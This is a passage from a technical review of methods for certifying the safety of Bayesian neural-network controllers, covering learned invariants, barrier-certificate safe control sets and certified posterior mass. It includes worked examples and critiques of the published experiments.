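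*Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems* (Lechner, 2022) shows one learned set after the first and fifth iterations. It also has similar pictures for an inverted pendulum, where the first guess violates the conditions and the final set, after several counterexamples, passes all checks.

Solvers often cannot handle a strict inequality such as g(x′) < 0, so Lechner suggests replacing it with g(x′) ≤ −δ for a small positive δ. This weakens the proof, because the solver then misses steps that end where g lies between −δ and 0. Such a state is outside the set, and the check does not cover what happens from there. Searching for g(x′) ≤ 0 would be sound, but it would raise some false alarms for steps that end exactly on the boundary.

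### Labels from simulation

Samples of only the initial and unsafe states give the learner no information about the states in between. Lechner and colleagues therefore add an optional step called bootstrapping. They draw random states from the whole state space, simulate a finite run from each, and add the states to D_spec before training. A state gets label 0 if its run reaches an unsafe state and label 1 if it does not.

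These labels can be wrong. A run that stays safe for a limited time may fail later, and another run from the same state may fail with different weights from the box. Even if every run from a state stays safe forever, a particular invariant need not contain that state. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 is a valid invariant for all weights between 0.2 and 1.2. A simulation from x = 1.1 also stays safe, so bootstrapping gives this state label 1. The valid invariant then has a positive loss because it excludes the state.

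The zero-loss theorem therefore does not apply to training with simulated labels. Its proof assumes that every label in D_spec comes from an initial or an unsafe state, but the paper's algorithm also adds the simulated labels to D_spec. The error does not affect safety, since the solver never uses the labels. A wrong label can only make a valid invariant harder to find, and in the experiments bootstrapping helped far more often than it hurt.

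### Growing the box

The procedure so far tests one given radius. To find a large safe box, Lechner and colleagues start with a small radius and increase it until a test fails or time runs out. Their example schedule is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. Each test starts from the network g and the data D_spec of the last successful one, which they say is much faster than starting afresh.

Zeng and colleagues object that the method cannot reuse its results for smaller weight sets. They are right about the proofs, because an invariant for a small box may fail for weights that only a larger box contains, so the solver has to prove closedness again from scratch. The search can still reuse the old network, which is a good starting point if the new invariant has a similar shape. The old counterexamples would also remain valid, since every step that is possible with the smaller box is possible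 with the larger one, but the method's paper does not list them among the things it reuses.

The schedule limits how precise the result can be. If the test succeeds at 2σ and fails at 3σ, the largest radius the method could certify may be anywhere between the two.

### What "Unsafe" means

If time runs out before a candidate passes, the algorithm returns "Unsafe". The name is misleading because a failed search doesn't prove that the box is unsafe. The search may have failed only because g has too few neurons, training got stuck or the solver was too slow. The paper's correctness theorem covers only the answer "Safe".

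The counterexamples found while learning the invariant refute only candidate sets. For instance, the step from p = v = 0.65 leaves the square even though the controller is safe. Refuting a box requires a complete run that starts in an initial state, uses only weights from the box and ends in an unsafe state. Lechner and colleagues leave a method for finding such runs to future work.

### The experiments

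Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three systems. The first is the linear system with p and v. The second is an inverted pendulum, which the controller must keep upright with limited torque. The pendulum starts within 30 degrees of vertical, and a state is unsafe if it leans by more than about 52 degrees or swings too fast. They replaced the sine in the equations of motion with a piecewise linear function so that a MILP solver could handle the problem. In the third, an agent moves up, moves down or stays still to avoid an intruder that comes one unit closer at every step. Unlike the other two, this system does not settle at a resting point.

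For each system, the researchers tested one controller with random weights in all layers and one with random weights only from the second layer on. The second controller avoids splitting the inputs into positive and negative parts. For the linear system and the pendulum, the controllers have 16 hidden neurons, which gives 65 random weights in the first case and 17 in the second. The invariant networks have 12 hidden neurons for these two systems and 32 for collision avoidance. The researchers ran the commercial solver Gurobi on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 32 GB of memory.

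The experiments compare three versions of the algorithm. One stops after the first candidate, another retrains on counterexamples but starts with only initial and unsafe states, and the last also uses bootstrapping. The table shows the largest radius that each version certified, with the runtime in seconds.

| System | Random weights | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
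| Linear system | second layer on | none (3 s) | 1.5σ (569 s) | 2σ (760 s) |
| Linear system | all layers | 0.2σ (3 s) | 0.5σ (6 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
| Pendulum | second layer on | none (2 s) | 2σ (220 s) | 2σ (40 s) |
| Pendulum | all layers | none (2 s) | 0.2σ (1,729 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | second layer on | none (2 s) | none | 2σ (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance | all layers | none (2 s) | none | 1.5σ (225 s) |

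Retraining on counterexamples made the largest difference. Without it, the method succeeded in only one of six cases, and then only for a very small box. Without bootstrapping, the method found nothing for collision avoidance. Bootstrapping also raised the radius for the pendulum with all weights random from 0.2σ to 1.5σ. For the linear system with all weights random, it brought no improvement and the runtime rose from 6 to 96 seconds. The table gives one result per setting and the paper reports no repetitions, so smaller differences, such as 220 against 40 seconds, may be due to chance. Some runtimes are also for different radii, which makes them hard to compare.

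The radii are also on different scales. According to the notes accompanying Lechner and colleagues' code, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 if only the later layers are random and 0.05 if all layers are. A radius of 2σ therefore lets each weight move by 0.2 when only the later layers are random, while 1.5σ allows 0.075 when all layers are. For the linear system with all weights random, the certified radius of 0.5σ allows 0.025. These standard deviations match the paper's values for the priors, which suggests that the researchers fixed the spread of the weights in advance instead of learning it from data. If so, σ reflects a design choice more than real uncertainty about the controller.

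With a radius of 2σ, a single Gaussian weight falls within its interval about 95% of the time, but all the weights have to do so at once, which rarely happens. The section on certified mass gives the probability.

### Misprints in the test problems

Two of the three test problems cannot be correct as printed in the appendix. For collision avoidance, the intruder is at horizontal distance 5 in both the initial and the unsafe states. A state is initial if the agent's and the intruder's vertical positions are both between −2 and 2, and unsafe if they differ by at most 1. So 13 of the 25 initial states are already unsafe, and no invariant could exist for any controller. Yet the table lists certified boxes of up to 2σ.

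The unsafe states were presumably meant to have the intruder at distance 0. The agent would then have five steps to get out of the way, and nothing could go wrong once the intruder had passed. On that reading, the task has an infinite horizon only formally. This reading would also explain why bootstrapping mattered so much here, since the initial and unsafe samples would lie at distances 5 and 0, with no labels in between. Lechner's thesis, a year later, prints the same overlapping sets. The code contains the definitions that the experiments used, in a separate file for this environment.

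The pendulum equation has a different problem. It multiplies the effect of the torque by the time step of 0.05 but not the effect of gravity. At an angle of 30 degrees, gravity would add 4.9 to the angular velocity in one step, while the largest torque could remove only 0.47. The pendulum would exceed the velocity limit of 2 at once, whatever the controller did. If the effect of gravity is also multiplied by the time step, it adds about 0.25, which the torque can overcome.

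Both errors are probably in the write-up rather than the experiments, since the results would otherwise be impossible. But because of them, nobody can reproduce the two benchmarks from the paper alone.

### How far the checks scale

The closedness check takes the most computation. For the linear system and the pendulum, it contains 40 neurons, 16 from the controller and 12 from each of the two copies of g. Each neuron has a 0/1 variable for whether it is active, so there are about a trillion combinations. Collision avoidance has 80 neurons and about 10²⁴ combinations. A good solver rules out nearly all of them without examining them individually, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Zeng and colleagues note that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete.

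Even at this size, freely available solvers can handle only the linear system, and the other two need Gurobi, according to the notes to Lechner and colleagues' code.

Going from 17 random weights to 65 adds only a few variables to the problem, for the signs of the two inputs, because the weights themselves do not appear in it. But more random weights widen the range of actions under which an invariant must hold, which makes invariants rarer and harder to learn. This may be why the pendulum with all weights random took nearly half an hour to reach 0.2σ without bootstrapping.

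The published results therefore cover systems with two or three state variables and controllers with 16 hidden neurons. Zeng and colleagues attribute the method's limited efficiency to the solver-based check. They also point out that the method requires a discrete-time model, although many control problems are formulated in continuous time. Lechner and colleagues suggest scaling the method further by speeding up the solver with gradient-based searches for counterexamples, or by including verification in the training so that the learner produces networks that are easy to check.

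So far, larger systems have been easier to verify with proofs that do not learn an invariant. In 2025, researchers used a theorem prover to show that a car in a single highway lane never collides with the cars ahead of it or behind it, for trips of any length and for varying reaction times and braking forces. That proof covers a formal model of the car, not the weights of a network. It applies to a neural controller only if a runtime monitor keeps the controller's actions within the limits that the model assumes, or a separate verification shows that they stay within them.

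## Certifying many boxes through a set of safe actions

An invariant learned for one box of weights does not certify a larger box, so each increase in the radius needs a new proof. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by splitting the problem in two. They first use the dynamics to compute an interval of safe actions for every state, without involving the random weights. They then look for boxes of weights whose networks always choose actions from these intervals, which does not require analyzing the dynamics again. They add every box that passes to the certified set.

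### Safe control sets

A safe control set assigns a set of actions to each state in the domain Ψ, such that any continuous controller that always picks from these sets keeps the system safe. A single barrier certificate that works for all of these controllers is enough to establish a safe control set. If every network with weights in W picks from the safe control set in every state of Ψ, W is a safe weight set.

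Zeng and colleagues use intervals of the form

P(x) − γ ≤ u ≤ P(x) + γ

where P is a polynomial that imitates the mean network and γ is a margin that is the same in every state. (They write p(x) for the polynomial. The capital avoids confusion with the position p.) A larger γ leaves room for more networks.

The method assumes polynomial dynamics and replaces the mean network with a polynomial, so the barrier conditions become polynomial inequalities. For other dynamics, the paper suggests Taylor models, which approximate a function with a polynomial and bound the error.

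The coefficients of P are those that minimise the mean squared difference between P and the mean network on the states the system visits when simulated under that network. A quadratic has 6 coefficients with two state variables and 36 with seven.

The fit has no error bound, but safety doesn't depend on one, because the later check compares every network with P directly. A bad fit does leave less margin, however. If P differs from the mean network by 0.3 in some state and γ is 0.2, even the mean network fails the check. This is most likely in states that the simulated runs never visit, since the check covers those states and the fit doesn't use them.

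### The largest safe margin

The next step is to search for the largest γ for which a single barrier certificate B is valid for every action in the intervals. Conditions 1 and 2, on the initial and unsafe states, stay the same. Condition 3 now requires that, at every x in Ψ with B(x) = 0, B increases under the action P(x) + e for every e between −γ and γ. Because this holds for every such e, the certificate remains valid even if e changes over time.

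The mass on a line from the first section shows how this works. Its dynamics are ṗ = v and v̇ = u, its controller is u = −(p + v), and B = 1 − p² − pv − v² is a barrier certificate. If the action is −(p + v) + e instead, B changes at the rate

p² + pv + v² − (p + 2v)e

Where B is zero, p² + pv + v² equals 1 and p + 2v lies between −2 and 2, so the rate is positive for every e between −γ and γ if γ is below 0.5. At γ = 0.5, B stops rising in the state p = 0, v = 1. A different B might allow a larger margin, so the method optimises B and γ together.

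For most systems nobody can do this by hand, and checking that a general polynomial is never negative is computationally hard. Zeng and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition that is easier to check. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative, and a solver can search for such a sum by searching for a suitable matrix. With γ = 0.4, the rate of change of B in the example satisfies

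rate = ⅛(p + 2v − 4e)² + ⅜p² + 0.18 − ½B + 2(0.16 − e²)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. The squares are never negative, the term with B vanishes where B is zero, and the last term is at least zero whenever |e| ≤ 0.4. So the rate is at least 0.18 wherever condition 3 applies, which proves the condition.

The general program has the same structure. It requires that

rate − λ(x)·B(x) − Σⱼ ρⱼ(x)·hⱼ(x) − ξ(x, e)·(γ² − e²) − ε₁

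is a sum of squares. The inequalities hⱼ(x) ≥ 0 describe Ψ, ε₁ is a small positive number, λ can be any polynomial, and each ρⱼ and ξ must itself be a sum of squares. In the example λ = −½, ξ = 2 and ε₁ = 0.18, and the terms for Ψ are unnecessary. Conditions 1 and 2 get similar constraints.

Any solution of this program satisfies the original conditions, so the γ it returns is safe. The program can miss some solutions of the original conditions, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and because the solver considers only polynomials of limited degree. The program's best γ is therefore a lower bound on the true best. If it is too low, fewer networks will pass the later check, but those that pass are still safe.

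The program is non-convex because the unknown λ multiplies the unknown B, and ξ multiplies γ². The solver used, PENBMI, may therefore stop at a local optimum. This too would only reduce the margin, provided that the solution satisfies the constraints. Numerical solvers satisfy them only up to rounding errors. The constant ε₁ gives some slack, but a strict proof would need an exact check of the solver's output, and the paper doesn't describe one.

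Some systems may have no low-degree polynomial certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) represents the certificate as a neural network and builds verification into the training, so it needs no separate cycle of training and checking. Such a network would have to satisfy condition 3 for a whole interval of actions to replace the polynomial step here.

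### Checking one box of weights

With P and γ fixed, the algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior and puts a box around it that extends the same number of standard deviations in every direction. It has to show that every network in the box stays within γ of P in every state of Ψ. It does this by dividing Ψ into small blocks and testing

D + L·√n·δ ≤ γ

for each block. D is the largest difference between P and any network in the box at the centre of the block. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the difference can change per unit of distance. With n state variables and blocks of half-width δ, no point in a block is further than √n·δ from its centre. If one block fails, the algorithm discards the box.

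Zeng and colleagues obtain L by adding the Lipschitz constant of P to the largest Lipschitz constant of any network in the box. They compute this largest constant by extending a method that Avant and Morgansen (2021) developed for ordinary ReLU networks.

Here is one such check for the mass on a line. The controller

u = a₁·ReLU(p + v) + a₂·ReLU(−p − v) + c

has fixed weights in the hidden layer and random a₁, a₂ and c with means −1, 1 and 0. The mean network is exactly −(p + v), so P fits it perfectly, and the margin is 0.4 as before. Suppose the algorithm draws a₁ = −1.05, a₂ = 0.95 and c = 0.04, and the box extends 0.05 to each side of every weight.

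Take the block with centre p = 0.9, v = 0.3 and half-width 0.05. At the centre, P is −1.2 and the neuron that a₂ multiplies is inactive. Since a₁ lies between −1.10 and −1.00 and c between −0.01 and 0.09, the action lies between −1.33 and −1.11, so D is 0.13. The slope of the network is at most 1.10·√2 ≈ 1.56 in this block and the slope of P is √2 ≈ 1.41, so L is about 2.97. The corners are about 0.071 from the centre. The test gives

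0.13 + 2.97·0.071 ≈ 0.34

which is below 0.4, so the block passes.

The true largest difference in this block is only 0.14. The bound is much higher because it adds the two slopes, although the network and P slope in nearly the same direction and their difference hardly changes. With a half-width of 0.1, the test would give 0.55 and the block would fail, even though the true difference is 0.15. The loose bound therefore forces the algorithm to use many small blocks.

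The mixed-integer encoding of Lechner and colleagues would give the exact difference if P were linear. In the experiments, P has degree 2 or 3, so a solver for linear constraints would need a further approximation to handle P.

### Why the boxes add up

The certified set is the union of all boxes that pass. Because the boxes share one certificate, this union is safe even if the controller redraws its weights, which is not guaranteed for the union of two arbitrary safe weight sets. Whichever box the weights come from, the action lies within γ of P, so B increases wherever B is zero.

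This does not extend to boxes from separate runs of the method. A second run with a different polynomial produces a different certificate, and a state on the safe side of one may be on the unsafe side of the other.

A union of boxes can also have a less regular shape than a single box around the mean. Lechner and colleagues called their boxes "a somewhat restrictive shape" and suggested more general shapes as future work. But the fixed margin around P still limits the union. A network that brakes much harder than P fails the test, even if braking that hard is safe.

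### The price of covering the whole domain

A box has to pass the test in every block of Ψ, including blocks that the system can never reach. Suppose Ψ is the square in which |p| and |v| are at most 1.5, divided into 900 blocks of half-width 0.05. In the corner block with centre p = v = 1.45, the networks in the example box differ from P by up to 0.30, and the test gives 0.51, so the box fails because of states that are already unsafe.

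The barrier argument only requires testing the blocks that contain states where B is zero, because a trajectory must cross one of those states to reach the unsafe side. In the example, about 90 of the 900 blocks contain such states, and the box passes in all of them. Zeng and colleagues test all of Ψ because they define the safe control set for every state in it. Skipping the other blocks would certify more weights in less time with the same guarantee.

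The number of blocks also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The largest system in the experiments has seven and uses γ = 0.1. Even if L were 1 and D were zero, the half-width could be at most 0.1/√7 ≈ 0.038. A domain of width 1 in every direction would then need 14 blocks per side, or about 105 million in total, and the algorithm might have to test all of them for each of up to 5,000 boxes. The published result therefore suggests a small domain, a very flat controller or a long computation.

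The paper does not show which, because it gives neither the domains nor any running times. It argues that its method is more efficient than the invariant-based one because polynomial optimisation scales better, but it does not support this with measurements. The researchers acknowledge that dividing the state space makes the construction slow, and they leave finding a better division to future work.

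The guarantee also ends as soon as the state leaves Ψ. For example, a robot that has to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a mapped area could leave the area, turn round and hit the obstacle on its way back, and the system would still count as safe under the definition.

Designers can close this gap by treating the edge of Ψ as unsafe. B must then be negative there, so no run can leave Ψ. The example already meets this condition, since B is at most −0.69 on the edge of the square.

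### The reported radii

Zeng and colleagues tested their method on the three systems from the invariant-based experiments, using the networks that Lechner and colleagues had published. They also tested it on six nonlinear systems of their own, for which they trained controllers with one hidden layer of 16 neurons and random weights in all layers.

A union of boxes has no single radius, so the researchers report the radius of a box that lies inside the union and contains the posterior mean. The first table compares this radius with the largest radius that the invariant-based method certified.

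| System | Random weights | γ | Safe actions | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | second layer on | 0.5 | 2.0σ | 2σ |
| Linear system | all layers | 0.4 | 2.3σ | 0.5σ |
| Pendulum | second layer on | 0.8 | 2.4σ | 2σ |
| Pendulum | all layers | 1.8 | 2.4σ | 1.5σ |
| Collision avoidance | second layer on | 0.2 | 3.4σ | 2σ |
| Collision avoidance | all layers | 0.5 | 3.0σ | 1.5σ |

The second table gives the results for the nonlinear systems.

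| System | State variables | γ | Degree of B | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin's car | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.6σ |
| Oscillator | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.0σ |
| Academic 3D | 3 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.7σ |
| Bicycle steering | 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 3.0σ |
| Chesi 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.9σ |
| LALO20 | 7 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.9σ |

LALO20 comes from a model of a molecular network that produces oscillations in slime mould cells. It has more than twice as many state variables as the largest system in the invariant-based experiments, but the controllers have the same number of hidden neurons. The paper puts the posterior probability of the whole union between 82% and 99% for all twelve controllers. The next section examines these figures.

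In the first table, the new method's radius equals the older method's in one row and is larger in the other five. For the older method, Lechner and colleagues tested several radii and reported the largest that passed. That method might have certified a somewhat larger radius that they did not test, so a gap like the one between 2σ and 2.4σ may not reflect a real difference. The gap between 0.5σ and 2.3σ for the linear system is probably too large to explain this way, since 1.5σ and 2σ were tested and passed for other controllers.

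The 5,000 boxes around the individual draws could not cover the reported box if they were small, as the paper describes them. A box in 17 dimensions has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 corners, and a box narrower than the reported one in every direction can cover at most one of them. Either some boxes around the draws were at least as wide as the reported one in at least one direction, or the researchers tested a box around the mean separately.

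### Whether the comparison is like for like

The three systems in the first table are discrete-time, but the method of Zeng and colleagues requires continuous time. Its condition on B applies only to states where B is zero, and a discrete-time system can jump from positive to negative B without passing through such a state. The researchers must therefore have converted either the systems or the condition. The paper doesn't explain how, and refers to an online repository for the details of the experiments.

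Converting a discrete-time system to continuous time can change which weights are safe. The one-weight system x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) with u = −w·x has the natural continuous counterpart ẋ = 0.2x + u. In continuous time, every weight from 0.2 upwards is safe, because a stronger push towards zero brings the state there faster. In discrete time, weights above 2.2 make the state overshoot zero and grow in magnitude. With w = 2.5, each step multiplies the state by −1.3, and a run from 0.6 passes the limit of 1.2 in three steps. A radius certified for a continuous version therefore does not guarantee safety for the discrete original.

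Two of the original systems also limit the action to between −1 and 1, which is not a polynomial operation. For the pendulum with all weights random, the safe margin is 1.8, so the interval of safe actions is wider than the motor's range. This is possible if the network's outputs are far beyond the motor's torque limit, since all outputs beyond it have the same effect, or if the converted system has no torque limit. The paper doesn't specify which applies.

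Collision avoidance raises another problem, because the definition of a safe control set covers only continuous controllers and this agent switches between three moves (−1, 0 and 1). Its controller has three outputs, while the paper presents the method for a single output and says that several can be handled similarly. One could fit a polynomial and a margin for each output, but the agent would still not be a continuous controller.

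The printed probabilities suggest that the researchers used a network with a single output. When the weights are random from the second layer on, a network with three outputs has 51 random weights and a network with one output has 17. A box of radius 3.4σ around the mean has probability 0.97 with 51 weights and 0.99 with 17, and the printed value is 0.99. For the older method's box of radius 2σ, however, the printed value is 0.09, which matches 51 weights. The two radii in that row therefore probably belong to different controllers.

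The nonlinear systems avoid these problems because they are continuous from the start and the researchers trained the controllers themselves. But no other method has results on the same controllers, so the second table shows what this method can do, but not that it does better than the alternatives.

### Certified boxes for policies with discrete actions

No later method for BNN controllers in a closed loop appears to have been published. The passage on safe weight sets in the 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* describes the search for a safe positive invariant.

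The closest newer work, *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), certifies a box of weights around an ordinary trained controller. It applies to an agent that has learned one task safely and then has to adapt to another without becoming unsafe on the first. The agent's network scores each action in a finite list, and once deployed, the agent always takes the action with the highest score.

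Instead of a model of the dynamics, the method requires a function that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The method lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions in that state. It then searches for the largest box around the trained weights in which every network takes a safe action in all the listed states.

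The method checks a candidate box with interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. This is fast, but the bounds get looser with every layer, which limits the size of the box. The optimisation that enlarges the box comes from work on "locally invariant domains", which are regions of weight space where a model keeps a specified property. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies these domains to continual learning.

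Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds, Poisoned Apple and Frozen Lake (where the agent must avoid holes in the ice). Agents whose weights stayed in the box remained safe on the original task after adapting to a new one. Agents trained with elastic weight consolidation, a common method that only penalises changes to important weights, sometimes lost their safe behaviour.

The guarantee has no time limit, although the labels cover only the next step. An agent in a safe state takes an action that cannot lead to an unsafe state, so the next state is also safe, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The set of safe states is therefore an invariant shared by every network in the box. The argument would still hold if the agent drew new weights from the box at every step.

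This works only if every listed state has at least one safe action. In a grid world the agent can usually step away from a hole, but a system with momentum may be unable to avoid an unsafe state even before it reaches one, as the linear system is at p = v = 1.1. To use the method there, an engineer would have to label all such states as unsafe too, which amounts to finding an invariant first. The system would also need a finite grid of states, since the method lists them one by one.

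## How much of the posterior can be certified

A safe weight set is of little use if the posterior hardly ever draws from it. The certified mass m is the posterior probability of the certified set W:

m = ∫_W q(w) dw

If the controller rejects draws outside the certified set, m is the share of draws it keeps. If it rejects none and draws its weights once per run, m is a lower bound on the probability that the run is safe. If it instead redraws them at each of T steps, the bound falls to mᵀ, which is about 0.00004 for m = 0.99 and T = 1,000.

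### The mass of a centred box

A Gaussian weight lies within k standard deviations of its mean with probability 2Φ(k) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the posterior treats d weights as independent, they all do so with probability

m = (2Φ(k) − 1)^d

For k = 2, the probability that all weights lie inside their intervals is 0.954 for one weight, 0.45 for 17 weights and 0.09 for 51. For k = 0.5 and 65 weights, it is 0.383⁶⁵, or about 8·10⁻²⁸. On average, 40 of those 65 weights lie outside their intervals, and one is enough to reject the draw.

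If the weights are correlated, the product is still a lower bound on the mass of a centred box. This follows from Šidák's inequality, which holds for any Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviations.

Lechner and colleagues published the radii of their boxes but not the probabilities, which Zeng and colleagues later added. The table compares those probabilities with the formula, using the layer sizes Lechner and colleagues give.

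| System | Random weights | Radius | m by the formula | m as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 17 | 2σ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Linear system | 65 | 0.5σ | 8·10⁻²⁸ | 3.6·10⁻⁴¹ |
| Pendulum | 17 | 2σ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pendulum | 65 | 1.5σ | 9·10⁻⁵ | 9.0·10⁻⁷ |
| Collision avoidance | 51 | 2σ | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Collision avoidance | 115 | 1.5σ | 7·10⁻⁸ | 7.0·10⁻¹¹ |

The two columns agree when only the weights from the second layer on are random. When all layers are random, the printed values match the formula only if the number of weights is taken as 97 instead of 65, and 163 instead of 115. The differences, 32 and 48, are the numbers of connections from two and three inputs to 16 hidden neurons, so the count behind the printed values seems to include every first-layer connection twice.

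The discrepancy may arise because Lechner and colleagues split each input into a positive and a negative part. If their software gives each part its own weight, the first layer has twice as many connections as the published sizes imply, and the printed values are correct. Neither paper mentions this. The same count also fits the new boxes that Zeng and colleagues computed for the linear system and the pendulum. For example, a radius of 2.3σ gives the printed 0.12 with 97 weights, but 0.24 with 65. The count does not fit their box for collision avoidance, where a radius of 3.0σ gives 0.64 with 163 weights but the paper prints 0.71. A network with one output instead of three would have 129 weights under this count and give a mass of 0.71, so Zeng and colleagues may have used a different controller there. For the six controllers they trained themselves, the printed masses match the ordinary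 count, so the discrepancy probably comes from the older networks and not from a mistake in the formula. It makes no practical difference for the three older boxes, which contain almost none of the posterior mass under either count.

A centred box can also lose probability when only one side of the mean is dangerous, because it stops at the same distance on both sides. In the earlier one-weight example, this lowered the probability only from 0.994 to 0.988. With 300 independent weights, each with the same safe interval as in that example, the centred box would have a probability of 0.02 and the full product of intervals 0.15.

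### Why wide networks are harder

The radius needed to reach a high mass grows slowly with the number of weights. A mass of 0.9 requires a radius of about 2.7σ for 17 weights, 3.2σ for 65 and 5.3σ for a million. Gaussian tails fall so quickly that a small increase in the radius makes up for many more weights.

The harder limit is how differently the networks in such a box can behave. Take a neuron with n inputs, all equal to 1, and ignore its bias. If the weights vary independently with standard deviation σ, their deviations partly cancel, and the neuron's total input has a standard deviation of √n·σ. But a certificate has to cover the corner of the box where every weight deviates by kσ in the same direction, which shifts the total by n·kσ, or k√n times its standard deviation.

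The next table shows this for a layer with n inputs and n neurons, which has n² weights. The radius is the one that gives these weights a joint mass of 0.9.

| Inputs n | Weights | Radius | Typical variation | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 3.1σ | 2.8σ | 25σ | 9 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 3.9σ | 5.7σ | 124σ | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 32σ | 5,300σ | 168 |

The radius grows by a factor of 1.7 from the first row to the last, and the ratio grows by a factor of 19. The gap can widen further with more layers, because the worst case in one layer feeds into the worst case in the next.

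The margin for safe actions depends on the controlled system and does not grow with the network. Suppose the neuron in the last row is the output and its action may deviate by at most γ. The box fits only if 5,300σ is at most γ, which limits the action's typical variation to γ/168. A high certified mass therefore requires an almost deterministic controller, although the system would tolerate far more variation.

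This also means that m can be misleading on its own. The box for the linear system with all weights random extends 0.025 (0.5σ, with σ = 0.05) to each side of the means. If the designer reduced σ to 0.008 and kept the means, the same box would have a mass of about 0.9 for 65 weights. The proof would not change, and the controller would be no safer after rejection, although it would start with less randomness. A useful report of certified mass therefore also gives the standard deviations or, better, the spread of the actions.

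Other shapes allow a smaller worst-case shift in the action. With 17 random output weights, including the bias, and all hidden outputs equal to 1, the centred box with mass 0.9 allows the action to shift by 47σ. A ball around the mean with the same mass has a radius of 5.0σ and allows a shift of only 21σ, because it excludes the corners where all the weights deviate at once. A direct limit on the sum of the 17 deviations would allow 6.8σ, but it would control the action only in states with exactly these hidden outputs. The mixed-integer encoding of Lechner and colleagues would need changes to handle the ball or the direct limit, since it relies on every weight varying independently.

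### The reported masses of unions

The paper gives the following masses for the unions of boxes that Zeng and colleagues certified and for the boxes around the mean whose radii appeared in the previous section.

| System | Random weights | Box containing the mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | second layer on | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear system | all layers | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | second layer on | 0.76 | 0.96 |
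| Pendulum | all layers | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance | second layer on | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance | all layers | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Dubin's car | all layers | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Oscillator | all layers | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Academic 3D | all layers | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Bicycle steering | all layers | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Chesi 3 | all layers | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| LALO20 | all layers | 0.58 | 0.95 |

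The unions contain much more posterior mass than the older method ever achieved. Up to 5,000 boxes around posterior draws can hold that much only if they are wide enough.

We can calculate the average mass of such a box. Take one weight and measure everything in standard deviations. The centre c of the box and a new draw w are independent standard normal variables, so w − c has variance 2. The new draw is within k of the centre with probability 2Φ(k/√2) − 1. For d weights, the average mass of the box is

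(2Φ(k/√2) − 1)^d

The average mass of a box around a posterior draw is always less than the mass of a box of the same size centred on the peak, because a typical draw lies away from the peak in many directions. N boxes around draws together hold at most N times this average, and less if they overlap or if some fail the check.

On average, 5,000 boxes with a radius of 1σ can hold at most 8% of the posterior for 17 weights and at most 2·10⁻¹⁵ of it for 65. To reach the masses in the table, the boxes would need a radius of at least 1.2σ for the linear system with 17 random weights, 2.2σ for Dubin's car with 65 and 2.7σ for LALO20 with 145. The radii would actually have to be larger, because boxes this wide overlap heavily.

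The paper calls the boxes small but gives their half-width only as λΣ, where Σ is the posterior covariance, and doesn't state the value of λ. It also doesn't make clear how overlapping boxes are handled. A step named "removeDuplicates" comes before the probability calculation, but the paper says only that this step is based on earlier work by Wicker and colleagues.

The way software handles overlaps can greatly change the result. For example, the squares [0, 2] × [0, 2] and [1, 3] × [1, 3] have a total area of 8 if their shared unit square is counted twice, but their union has area 7. If software instead joins the intervals for each coordinate, it gets the square [0, 3] × [0, 3], which has area 9 and includes unchecked points such as (0.5, 2.5) that are in neither original square. In 17 dimensions, with the same intervals in every coordinate, the joined box has nearly 500 times the volume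 of the union.

Wicker and colleagues describe their own step as merging overlapping boxes "iteratively over each dimension". This could mean correctly dividing the boxes into separate pieces, or joining intervals in the way just described. The second reading would explain the figures of Zeng and colleagues surprisingly well. With 5,000 draws, the range from the smallest to the largest value of one weight contains on average 4,999/5,001 of its probability. If all draws passed the check and the software joined the intervals separately for each weight, the product of the joined intervals would have an expected mass of about 0.97 for 65 or 81 weights, 0.96 for 97 and 0.94 for 145, even if the boxes were narrow. For their nonlinear systems, Zeng and colleagues report 0.96 and 0.98 with 65 weights, 0.96 twice with 81, 0.96 with 97 and 0.95 with 145.

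The same reading would explain how small boxes could cover the large box around the mean, which otherwise seems impossible. The largest centred box inside such a product would typically have a radius of 3.0σ to 3.1σ, and the reported radii for these systems are 2.6σ to 3.0σ.

This agreement doesn't prove that the software joined intervals in this way, because boxes that really were wide could also produce high masses. The researchers' code would show which explanation is right. If the software did join intervals this way, the reported sets contain combinations of weights that no check covered, and their probabilities are not certified masses. The range from 0.82 to 0.99 is best treated as unconfirmed until someone has verified the box width and the merging step. The same doubt applies to the masses of the boxes containing the mean, because the paper extracts these boxes from the union, but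 running the range check once on each box would be enough to confirm them.

A designer who has a barrier certificate can also check single networks instead of boxes, because the check works for a box of radius zero. All networks that pass share the same certificate. The certified set is then every weight vector that passes, and it contains every box that would pass as a whole. The fraction of posterior draws that pass estimates its posterior mass m. If 4,800 out of 5,000 pass, m is about 0.96, give or take half a percentage point. Only this estimate is statistical, and the safety of the accepted networks is still certain. However, the controller must run the full check on every new draw instead of comparing the weights with stored intervals.

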